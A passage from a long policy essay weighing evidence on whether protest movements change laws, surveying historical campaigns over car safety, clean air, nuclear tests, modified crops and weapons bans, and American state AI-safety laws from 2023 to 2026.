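These findings seem hard to reconcile with the Tea Party's 12.6 votes per protester. Part of the explanation may be that Tea Party members set up groups that met regularly after the rally, whereas Gethin and Pons describe many recent protests as spontaneous gatherings, arranged on social media, without stable leaders. The Tea Party may also have been exceptional, and researchers may have studied it for that reason.

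Good evidence of this kind is scarce. Social Change Lab, a British non-profit that studies protest, chose what it considered the five best studies of how protests affect voters. The review *Do protests work* then set two of them aside because they relied on correlations. Two of the remaining three, one by Madestam and colleagues and one by Wasow, used rainfall to estimate the effect of protests.

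### How often movements change the law

Votes and opinions are only steps towards a law. Most research on whether public pressure changes laws compares years or places without using chance variation, such as the weather, so it deserves less confidence.

*The Impact of Political Parties, Interest Groups, and Social Movement Organizations on Public Policy* (Burstein and Linton, 2002) collected results from leading journals and found that these organisations affected policy no more than about half the time researchers looked for an effect. The true rate may be lower, since journals tend to publish positive results and scholars tend to study well-known movements. Burstein's companion review (2003) found that public opinion substantially affects policy, especially on salient issues, and that the effect remains when researchers account for organised groups. This is the best statistical support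 for Hibbard's claim about the popular will, though it is in some tension with Gilens and Page's findings.

If public opinion drives much of the change in policy, protest may matter by making legislators notice that opinion. Agnone (2007) tested this in *Amplifying Public Opinion*, using American federal environmental laws from 1960 to 1998. Favourable opinion had a greater effect on the number of laws passed in years with more protest. The finding is plausible, but it rests on only 39 years, and environmental law, protest and concern all rose sharply together around 1970.

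Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, was more pessimistic. He followed the American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995 and found that protest had little effect by itself, but more when public opinion was favourable and the movement had allies in power. The campaigns against nuclear power and weapons did worse than the environmental one, which is a worrying sign for an AI movement because governments also regard AI as a matter of national security.

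Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, noted that most studies find the largest movements had some influence but do not establish how much. They also urged researchers to study what happens after an issue first gets politicians' attention. King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005) had already done this for women's suffrage in the American states. Suffragists helped to get bills introduced, but they had less influence as the bills approached a final vote, when legislators had more at stake. A legislator risks almost nothing by introducing a bill, so the number of AI bills is a poor measure of a movement's strength.

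### The radical flank effect

Many movements have a radical wing that alarms the public. The radical flank effect is the change this wing causes in support for the moderates. The radicals might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they might discredit everyone who shares the cause.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments, a total of 2,772 people read about either an animal rights movement or a climate change movement. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the other group in the movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, readers thought the moderates less extreme, identified with them more and supported them more.

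Radical demands did not have this effect in the experiments. This gives little support to the claim, sometimes made by campaigners, that a call to ban superintelligence makes licensing look moderate. It also gives little reason to expect MIRI's campaign to help Hibbard's rules, because MIRI's demand is radical but its tactics, treaties and briefings, are conventional.

Researchers were able to check the result against a real protest in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent several days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support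 it more. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else in those weeks could have affected both people's awareness of Just Stop Oil and their views of Friends of the Earth.

Greater support for Friends of the Earth does not necessarily produce a new law. Radical tactics may also hurt the groups that use them, since Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in 2020 that blocking roads and damaging property reduced support for the movements responsible. Britain's Parliament also responded to the blockades with the Public Order Act of 2023, which created new offences aimed at such tactics. The next government, led by Labour, adopted Just Stop Oil's central demand, an end to new oil and gas licences. But Labour had other reasons to favour that policy, so, as with net zero, it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed.

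### What helps, and whether it would help with technical rules

Of the conditions that help public pressure change policy, the issue's salience to the public has the strongest evidence, from Culpepper's cases and Burstein's review. The evidence for having allies in office is the next strongest. Giugni found that protest needed either such allies or favourable public opinion to affect policy, and the Tea Party gained much of its power by helping to elect sympathetic Republicans.

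A specific demand also seems to help. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Groups with a single issue tended to do better than those with several, and groups that wanted to remove their opponents nearly always failed. The second finding counts in favour of Hibbard's proposal, which would leave the developers in business, while a ban on superintelligence would end the work that some of them exist to do.

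The case that public pressure works better when elites are divided depends more on histories of particular movements than on statistics, but Culpepper's theory suggests why division would matter. Legislators defer to an industry when its experts all give the same advice. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and Mark Zuckerberg implied that no slowdown was needed, legislators could no longer simply defer to the industry.

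Almost all this evidence is about whether movements win, rather than whether the resulting rules are good. Agnone counted environmental laws, so a weak law counted as much as a strong one. The Tea Party mostly wanted Congress to tax and spend less, and a representative could do this by voting no. By contrast, a rule on what developers may reward in training needs a definition, a test and inspectors, and officials would have to keep revising it as methods change.

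Much of the work of turning a law into detailed rules happens after the public has stopped watching. In 2010, while voters were still furious about the financial crisis, Congress adopted the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. It left the details to regulators, who took more than three years to finish them. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined the early stages of that process and found that members of the public sent thousands of letters, mostly copies of a form letter, while banks and their representatives held most of the meetings with officials. A movement for design rules would need its own engineers and lawyers in such meetings, years after its marches had ended.

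## What earlier movements did to the rules on technology

Hibbard expected a movement for regulating intelligent machines to resemble the environmental and consumer-safety movements and the campaigns against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He gave the comparison only one sentence. Decades have passed since those campaigns won their laws and treaties, long enough to see whether the rules changed what engineers built and what happened after most people stopped paying attention.

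### Cars

For decades American officials tried to make driving safer by improving roads, enforcing traffic laws and training drivers. In the mid-1950s doctors who treated crash victims proposed changing the car instead. They pointed out that a crash involves two collisions, one when the car hits something and another when the people inside hit the dashboard or the steering column. Carmakers can reduce injuries from the second collision by padding the dashboard, even though they can do little about drunk drivers.

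Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, took up this idea in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, and wanted the federal government to set safety standards for the vehicle itself. Congress moved quickly, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The Senate passed a bill by 76 votes to 0 in June 1966, the House passed its version by 371 to 0 in August, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the act on 9 September. The final act required the government to set standards, which Johnson's draft would only have allowed, and covered imported cars as well as American ones.

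Nader's book was only part of the cause. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’* (2021) is hostile to Nader, but it makes a good case that government insiders were responsible for much of the change. The Labor Department was paying Nader while he supplied Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee with questions and information. Congress had already let the agency that buys government cars require padded dashboards and stronger windscreens, and manufacturers had responded by changing all their cars.

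General Motors then helped its opponents. In July 1965 its executives told senators that the company had spent about $1.25 million on outside safety research in a year when it made $1.7 billion. It later put its whole safety budget at $193 million a year, but too late to undo the damage. Early in 1966 it emerged that the company had hired detectives to look for damaging information about Nader. Many supporters of the bill told *Fortune* that this conduct did more than anything else to prepare Congress for a tough law.

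Hibbard credited an educated public with making cars safer. Voters were angry, and they prevailed over a very rich industry, as his theory of lobbying would predict. But a scandal and some ambitious senators largely filled the role he wanted a movement to play. Hardly anybody marched, and the congressmen *Fortune* interviewed showed little interest in the theory of the second collision, in which occupants hit the inside of the car.

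The act is the most encouraging precedent for his proposal because it regulated how cars were designed. The new safety agency could order carmakers to develop equipment that they had no plans to build. But Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the agency lost six of the ten lawsuits over its rules that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence from the road that a technology worked, but few cars had the technology, which was why the agency was trying to require it. A developer challenging a rule on AI training could make the same demand, and regulators would have no evidence that the required method worked in practice until some developer had complied.

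The public also turned against the agency. Many 1974 model-year cars would not start until the driver buckled up. Safety campaigners thought this device could save 10,000 lives a year, but motorists hated it and flooded Congress with complaints. Congress banned the device, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

After that the agency turned to recalling defective cars, which courts and voters liked. Recalls do little for overall safety, because vehicle failure causes only about 2.4% of accidents. When the agency returned to writing rules around the turn of the century, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting. One safety campaigner told Congress in 2013 that the agency had issued more standards in its first five years than in the next forty.

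Estimates of how many lives the act saved vary widely. Common Dreams (2016) reports an estimate of 3.5 million between 1966 and 2014 from the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that Nader helped to found. The Center based its estimate on deaths per mile driven, attributing the entire fall in that rate to regulation. But the rate had already fallen from 8.8 deaths per 100 million miles in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, about 3.7% a year, before rising to 5.5 by 1965. If it had fallen at that earlier pace from 1965 onward, it would have been about 0.9 in 2014, slightly lower than the actual 1.1.

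Such a trend might not have continued by itself, so the act may still have done a great deal. The safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle technology, some of it adopted voluntarily, had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, less than a fifth of the campaigners' figure.

### Clean air

Americans were becoming worried about pollution well before the first Earth Day. The share who considered air pollution a somewhat or very serious problem rose from 28% in 1965 to 69% in 1970, according to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016). In January 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and fouled the beaches. On 22 April 1970 about 20 million people took part in Earth Day, and Congress suspended business so that members could appear before their constituents, according to EPA's *The Guardian*. On 31 December President Richard Nixon signed the Clean Air Act, which required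 carmakers to cut the pollution from new cars by 90% within about six years.

Earth Day, in April 1970, was not the only reason the Clean Air Act passed that year. Nixon had already signed a general environmental law on 1 January and proposed his own air-pollution bill in February. His likely opponent in the next election was Senator Edmund Muskie, known as "Mr. Clean", and each man tried to propose the stronger law. Nixon's bill was stronger than the one Muskie had introduced in December. Muskie's subcommittee then wrote a much stronger bill over the summer, and the Senate passed it 73 to 0. Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020) reports that Nixon considered a veto because of the car requirements, but his aides persuaded him to sign and seek changes later.

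*The Making of the Clean Air Act*, by Daniels, Follett and Davis, traces many of the law's most important provisions to closed meetings where most participants were not environmentalists. The public did not write the law and mostly did not understand it. Voters made clean air an issue that politicians competed to win, and a handful of senators and their staff decided what they would have to offer to win it. That kind of competition requires both parties to want the issue. In 2026 American voters trusted neither party much more than the other on AI, which leaves room for such a competition, but a president who calls the danger a hoax is not taking part in it.

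In a private poll for the White House in May 1971, 45% said that polluting plants should close even if many of their neighbours lost their jobs. Most AI polls do not test whether people would accept such a sacrifice, though people who would are harder to ignore than those who merely agree that safety matters.

Earth Day 1970 may have had a larger effect in the long run than at the time. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, found that places with unusually bad weather that day had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years later, and more carbon monoxide in the air.

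Congress limited what came out of a car's exhaust rather than prescribing a design, and left engineers to work out how to meet the limit. Carmakers protested that they couldn't, and officials and legislators postponed the deadlines several times. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases chemically, appeared on most new American cars in 1975, and cars met the main original limits around 1981, roughly six years late. The rule still succeeded, and it is probably the best model for a legislature that does not know how to make a machine safe. But while an inspector can measure exhaust with a probe, nobody has an equivalent instrument for what a machine has learned to pursue, so a law requiring 90% fewer dangerous goals would be meaningless.

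US emissions of six common pollutants fell by 68% between 1970 and 2013, while the economy more than tripled in size. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Clean Air Act had prevented 205,000 early deaths by 1990, compared with a scenario in which pollution controls stayed as they were in 1970. Some states, especially California, would surely have tightened their controls without the act, so the true figure is probably lower. It would have to be much lower for the act's costs to exceed its benefits.

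### Nuclear tests

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash, and one of them died that September. Researchers in St Louis later collected children's baby teeth and measured their levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that bomb tests release. Children born in 1963 had 50 times as much of it as those born in 1950, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

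The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) launched its campaign in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement calling on every country to stop testing nuclear weapons at once. Similar groups formed abroad. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended tests in October 1958 and resumed them in 1961. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

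Officials at the time gave the movement much of the credit. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* quotes Glenn Seaborg, then head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, on the "persistent pressure" from movements and influential people around the world. Jerome Wiesner, President John Kennedy's science adviser, thought SANE, the chemist Linus Pauling and the group Women Strike for Peace had done most to persuade Kennedy.

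The strongest competing explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped to found SANE, is part of both explanations. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Kennedy used him as a private messenger to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins met Khrushchev twice, helped to clear up a quarrel over inspections, and drafted part of the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. He was an insider by then, but Kennedy would have had less reason to choose him if he had not led a movement.

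The quarrel over the test ban was about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit. Khrushchev had got his colleagues to accept two or three visits, and Kennedy wanted more. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators solved the problem by leaving out underground tests, because countries could detect the other kinds from a distance. The nuclear powers then moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after signing.

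SANE had hoped that ending nuclear tests would be a first step towards disarmament, but the treaty dealt only with the fallout, which had been found in children's teeth. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* notes that pressure to end testing faded along with the fallout, and activists moved on to Vietnam. Governments did not sign a complete ban until 1996, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never come into force. An AI movement could likewise win rules on chatbots and data centres, then lose most of its supporters before it achieved its larger aims.

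### The freeze

The movement against nuclear weapons revived around 1980, when the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying the weapons. Ronald Reagan's military build-up, and careless remarks by some of his officials about surviving a nuclear war, led more people to join. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York. That autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

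The nuclear freeze never happened. Reagan opposed it, and in 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it. Around 70% of Americans told pollsters they supported a freeze, but millions of them evidently cared more about other issues.

Yet in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which went further than halting production. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed. Wittner argues in his longer history of the disarmament movement that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan into negotiating. Others credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, or the American build-up, which they think the Soviet Union could not match. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces Reagan's hatred of the weapons back decades before the freeze.

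Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates Reagan's change of tone to January 1984, before Gorbachev took office. Fischer attributes the change largely to Reagan's alarm after a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. The timing is evidence against giving Gorbachev all the credit. It fits the movement's account reasonably well, but Reagan's alarm could also explain the change without the movement's influence.

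The most defensible conclusion is that protest made it politically harder for Reagan to refuse to talk and helped his opponents in Congress trim some weapons programmes. Reagan and Gorbachev did much more than the protesters to shape the content of the 1987 treaty. This is a reason for an AI movement not to judge a campaign only by whether it gets exactly what it asks for.

### The same technology in different countries

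In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. All four began in the 1970s with similar fears about accidents and waste, so differences in the technology cannot easily explain why they fared differently. Kitschelt asked how readily each political system let outsiders influence decisions, and how well the government could carry them out.

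Sweden's political system was open and effective. The parties took up the issue, the country held a referendum in 1980, and parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010. France's system was closed and effective, and the country built its reactors despite large protests. The American system was open but bad at carrying out coherent policy, so opponents used hearings and lawsuits to delay projects and raise their cost. West Germany's system was closed and rather ineffective. Protesters occupied building sites, courts held up construction, and some campaigners gave up on the existing parties and helped found the Greens.

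The scheme puts four countries in four categories, one in each, so it fits them perfectly but has no other case to test it. France also had little coal or oil and would have wanted reactors under almost any constitution. American utilities cancelled many orders because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and interest rates had risen. Later events also fit the scheme poorly. Sweden closed only some of its reactors and has since decided to build more, while Germany, which was supposedly gridlocked, closed all of its reactors.

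Still, the American part of the comparison seems to fit AI policy. Local measures against data centres passed easily in 2026, while Congress had held years of hearings without passing a comprehensive AI law. Hibbard's proposal requires a government that can write and enforce a technical rule, which is different from one that many people can obstruct.

Europe and the United States came to regulate genetically modified crops differently. In March 1996, after years of official reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. That autumn, the first American shipments of modified soya reached Europe. Campaigners demanded labels and a halt to new approvals, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. From October 1998, EU governments approved no new modified crops for more than five years. Stricter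 EU rules on labelling and tracing applied from April 2004.

American farmers meanwhile planted genetically modified seeds on most of their maize and soya fields. In September 2000, maize that regulators had approved only for animals turned up in taco shells, but the scare soon passed. Large majorities told pollsters they wanted labels on genetically modified food. Vermont finally required them from July 2016, but within a month Congress overrode its law with a weaker national one that lets companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan. The national labelling requirement became compulsory in January 2022.

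Europe and America diverged partly because Europeans had just watched their food regulators fail and Americans had not. This supports the researchers who consider trust more important than knowledge, as differences in what people knew about biology explain little of the divergence. Different farm interests and legal systems also played a part.

The European rules reached design more directly than almost any other law in this history because they apply to a plant according to how it was made, while American regulators look mainly at the finished plant. But the European approach became outdated. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old rules also covered newer gene-editing methods, even where the resulting plant might be identical to one bred conventionally. EU negotiators did not agree to relax the rules for many such plants until December 2025. A law that governed one method of training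 a machine could become obsolete much faster.

### When scientists and officials led

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a laboratory might accidentally give a common bacterium the ability to cause cancer or resist antibiotics. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on how to resume the work safely. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their proposals into guidelines.

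These guidelines directly regulated design, requiring researchers to use secure laboratories for riskier work and, for some experiments, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. But they bound only people whose institutions took federal money, while companies followed them voluntarily.

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped shape the rules for recombinant DNA research after Harvard proposed a new laboratory for it. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the federal guidelines came out. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was openly hostile to the university, and the council asked scientists to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied the matter. None of the panel's members did such research. After months of evidence, they recommended allowing it with some extra precautions, which the council made law in February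 1977. The panel had learned enough about a difficult subject to recommend sensible rules, as the British citizens' juries on AI would do in 2019.

Congress nearly went further. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, and some would have created a national licensing system that also covered companies. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills and presented new evidence that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was harmless. None passed, and over the next few years the institutes relaxed the guidelines.

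This episode is the best case for leaving AI to specialists. The experts stopped voluntarily, wrote rules within two years and loosened them as they learned more, which a statute would have made difficult. The feared epidemic never came, but nobody can tell whether the precautions prevented it or the risk was always small. The researchers of 1974 also had unusually little to lose by waiting, since hardly any companies existed in the field, and they depended on a single funder that could cut them off. AI developers in 2026 had billions of dollars in revenue and no such funder.

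The 1972 ban on biological weapons owed still less to a mass campaign. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas test. Opponents of the Vietnam War were already attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon ordered a review, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued in it that germ weapons were of little military use. In November 1969 Nixon gave them up, a decision Joy later cited as a precedent for giving up intelligent machines. But the public anger had been about nerve gas, tear gas and herbicides, and Nixon kept the nerve gas while American forces continued to use the other two in Vietnam.

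The convention that followed, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, forbids developing or making biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It is a weaker precedent for AI than its coverage of development suggests, because the same tank of microbes can be used for a vaccine or a weapon, and whether the treaty allows it depends on what the owner intends.

Banning chemical weapons took longer but worked better. German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and a protocol banning the use of poison gas in war came into force in 1928, but it still let countries produce the gas. A convention that banned production and possession, and provided for inspections, came into force in 1997. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, though Syria's government had used chemical weapons after joining. Governments gave up these weapons after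 deciding that they were of little use in battle, and they are unlikely to decide the same about superintelligence.

### What success can cost

Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors is the best-measured example of a movement winning a restriction that may have done harm. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed the law requiring the closures in 2002. Angela Merkel's government first delayed them, then sped them up after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The last three reactors shut in April 2023.

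The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to estimate what would have happened if the reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had kept running. They found that coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the 2019 version of their paper, they put the cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, mostly from about 1,100 additional air pollution deaths a year. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year but reached the same conclusion.

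The closures would have saved lives overall if they prevented more than 1,100 deaths a year on average, using the earlier figure. If a serious accident killed 10,000 people, German reactors would have needed to have one about every nine years to reach that number, which is far more often than any country has had such accidents.

Germany burned much less coal in 2019 than in 2010, as defenders of the closures point out, but the economists claim that coal use would have fallen faster with the reactors open. A better reply is that the same political movement won generous subsidies for wind and solar power from 2000, which helped to make solar panels cheap worldwide. If Germany would not have had those subsidies without its anti-nuclear movement, the movement may have prevented more deaths than it caused. The estimate of deaths also depends on how dangerous small increases in soot are, which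 researchers cannot observe directly in any one person, so I trust the direction of the result more than the number.

Opponents of modified crops face a similar accusation over Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to poor children. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in introducing the rice. They assumed it was ready to plant, but breeders were still struggling to produce a variety with good yields, so regulation caused only part of the delay.

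Quillette blames the car safety campaign for lasting damage to General Motors, whose share price fell from $105 early in 1966 to $66 at the end of the year. But the Dow Jones index of leading American companies also fell by about a fifth between its February peak and December. The campaign may explain part of General Motors' larger fall, but it hardly explains the decades of decline that followed.

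In Germany, the harm came from what replaced the reactors. People who restrict a technology tend to compare it with a world without it, but what takes its place may be worse. For superintelligence, the worse alternative would be Hibbard's outlaw project.

### How long it took

The table shows the time between the event that brought mass attention and the date a law or treaty came into force. Choosing that event takes some judgement, so differences of a year or two mean little.

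| Case | Trigger | Main demand | Years to a binding rule | What the rule reached | Did it cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety, US | Nader's book, 1965 | Federal standards for vehicles | Under 1; first main standards after about 2 | Design | Yes, through imported cars |
| Clean air, US | Santa Barbara oil spill, 1969 | Less pollution | 2; cars met the main limits after about 12 | Design, through a limit on exhaust | Imported cars; other countries later copied it |
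| Nuclear tests | Fallout on a Japanese boat, 1954 | End all tests | Nearly 10 | Where countries could test | Yes, but France and China refused to sign |
| Nuclear freeze | Reagan's build-up, 1981 | Stop testing, making and deploying weapons | Never | Nothing | No |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Occupation of a reactor site at Wyhl, 1975 | No reactors | 27 | Whether plants could run | No |
| Modified crops, EU | Beef crisis and first soya imports, 1996 | Labels and a halt to approvals | 7 to 8; approvals stopped after about 2 | Design, by method of breeding | Yes, through imported food |
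| Modified crops, US | Unapproved maize in food, 2000 | Labels | 21 | Only the label | Imported food |
| Recombinant DNA, US | Cambridge hearings, 1976 | Local control of risky research | Under 1 in Cambridge; no national statute | Design and laboratory practice | The city's law did not, but other countries wrote similar guidelines |
| Biological weapons | Dead sheep in Utah, 1968 | Give up chemical and biological weapons | 7 | Development and possession | Yes, without inspectors |
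| Chemical weapons | Gas at Ypres, 1915 | No poison gas | 13 for use; 82 for production | Use, then production | Yes, eventually with inspectors |

The harm behind the two quick national laws was plain to everyone. About 49,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965, and city dwellers could see and smell dirty air. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so it has harmed no one. Recombinant DNA is the closest match in this respect, and a national movement hardly formed around it.

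Each of the treaties took at least seven years to come into force. Hibbard's plan needs a national law on design and then a treaty, which would have to cover an activity that is harder to see from a distance than a bomb test. Two governments might sign quickly once they are frightened enough, as in 1963, when the final talks took only 12 days. But those talks followed years of negotiation and succeeded by dropping the part that needed inspectors.

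### The campaigns nobody remembers

Famous cases make movements look more successful than they are, because people remember the ones that won. Suppose that 100 campaigns ask for new rules on a technology, and 30 win while 70 get nothing. If historians write about every winner and only ten of the losers, a reader of those 40 cases will conclude that campaigns succeed three times out of four, when the true rate is three in ten. The reader will also learn far more about what winners did than about whether losers did the same things. Factors that seem to explain a win, such as an angry book, a sympathetic senator and a clumsy company, may also have been present in dozens of campaigns that failed.

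The bias also affects the lesson about costs. Economists study Germany's reactor closures partly because the decision was so dramatic. Fewer studies examine rules that worked without much notice, or whose small harms were spread across many people.

Computing also had campaigns that are now forgotten. In March 1964 a group of American academics, activists and writers sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that computers and automatic machines would break the link between work and income. They wanted a guaranteed income for everyone and public planning of how the machines spread. A federal commission on automation reported in 1966 that slow economic growth was the main cause of unemployment, and Congress wrote no rules for the machines. Linus Pauling signed the memorandum less than a year after his campaign against nuclear testing had helped to produce the test-ban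 treaty.

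## What campaigns changed in AI law, 2023 to 2026

Several American states passed laws on advanced AI between 2023 and 2026, and voters restricted data centres in dozens of towns. None of these measures specifies what developers must reward in training, which is the central point of Hibbard's draft rule. The table shows how close each of the main decisions came to such a requirement.

| Decision | What campaigners wanted | What happened | Effect on design |
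|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans before training, a way to shut models down, outside audits | Passed, then vetoed | Would have applied before training began |
| US Senate vote, July 2025 | No federal freeze on state AI laws | Senators removed the freeze, 99 to 1 | None, but states stayed free to act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Became law | Developers choose their own methods |
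| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety plans, and no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Became law without the limit on release | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Reports on safety and incidents | Became law | Indirect |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A binding law | Six companies made voluntary promises | Depends on the companies |
| Data-centre measures, November 2026 | Limits on building | Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests | None |

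### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the means to shut the model down completely. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The bill came closer to Hibbard's scheme than any later state law in the table, although its auditors, unlike his inspectors, would not have judged the machine's goals.

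The Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode co-sponsored the bill. Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Polls that supporters commissioned found nearly 80% of voters in favour, but the California Chamber of Commerce's poll found 28% in favour and 46% against. A gap that wide suggests most people had no opinion of the bill until a pollster described it to them.

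The legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Few voters were likely to punish him for the veto, while signing the bill would have annoyed some of the most important companies in his state.

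Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. In the meantime he had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. The new law has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. It protects employees who report dangers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law covers some models that have no customers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the law's heavier duties.

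Anthropic endorsed SB 53, pointing out that leading developers already published safety plans. Much the same campaigners had pressed for SB 53 and for SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, and the main difference between the two was how much they required. The campaigners may still deserve much of the credit for SB 53, because Newsom might never have commissioned the academics without a popular-sounding bill to veto.

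### The fight over who may regulate

The industry's allies in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The Senate removed the freeze on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the freeze, as had child-safety groups and musicians who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of their voices.

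The victory was less decisive than the margin makes it look. Senator Ted Cruz had championed the freeze but voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed and he could no longer win. The campaign did not need mass protest, because many of its most useful members already held office and were defending their own powers.

In November 2025, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were looking for another way to get a similar freeze through Congress. They did not find one, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Broadband Breakfast, it created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. The order also called for a national standard to replace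 state laws except those on child safety, evidently because campaigners on present harms had made those too risky to override.

An order can discourage states even if it cannot cancel their laws. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that mostly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change that was already likely.

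The industry had less success in Connecticut. Its trade group CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA's economist counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which about one in nine passed. The group uses this count to argue for a single national rule.

### New York, Illinois and private inspectors

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer. The version it passed would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after the legislature agreed to remove the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3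 million, and bring most of the text into line with California's law.

In both states, campaigners persuaded legislators to pass a strong bill, and the governor then insisted on a weaker one. American suffragists similarly had more influence over which bills legislators introduced than over final votes. Governors also negotiate in private, where a company's lawyers can object to clauses that voters will never read.

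Illinois became the third state to adopt the reporting standard when it added SB 315 in 2026. Because the states agree, companies will find it harder to complain of conflicting rules. The agreement also means that a compromise Newsom could accept in 2025 now influences what other states demand.

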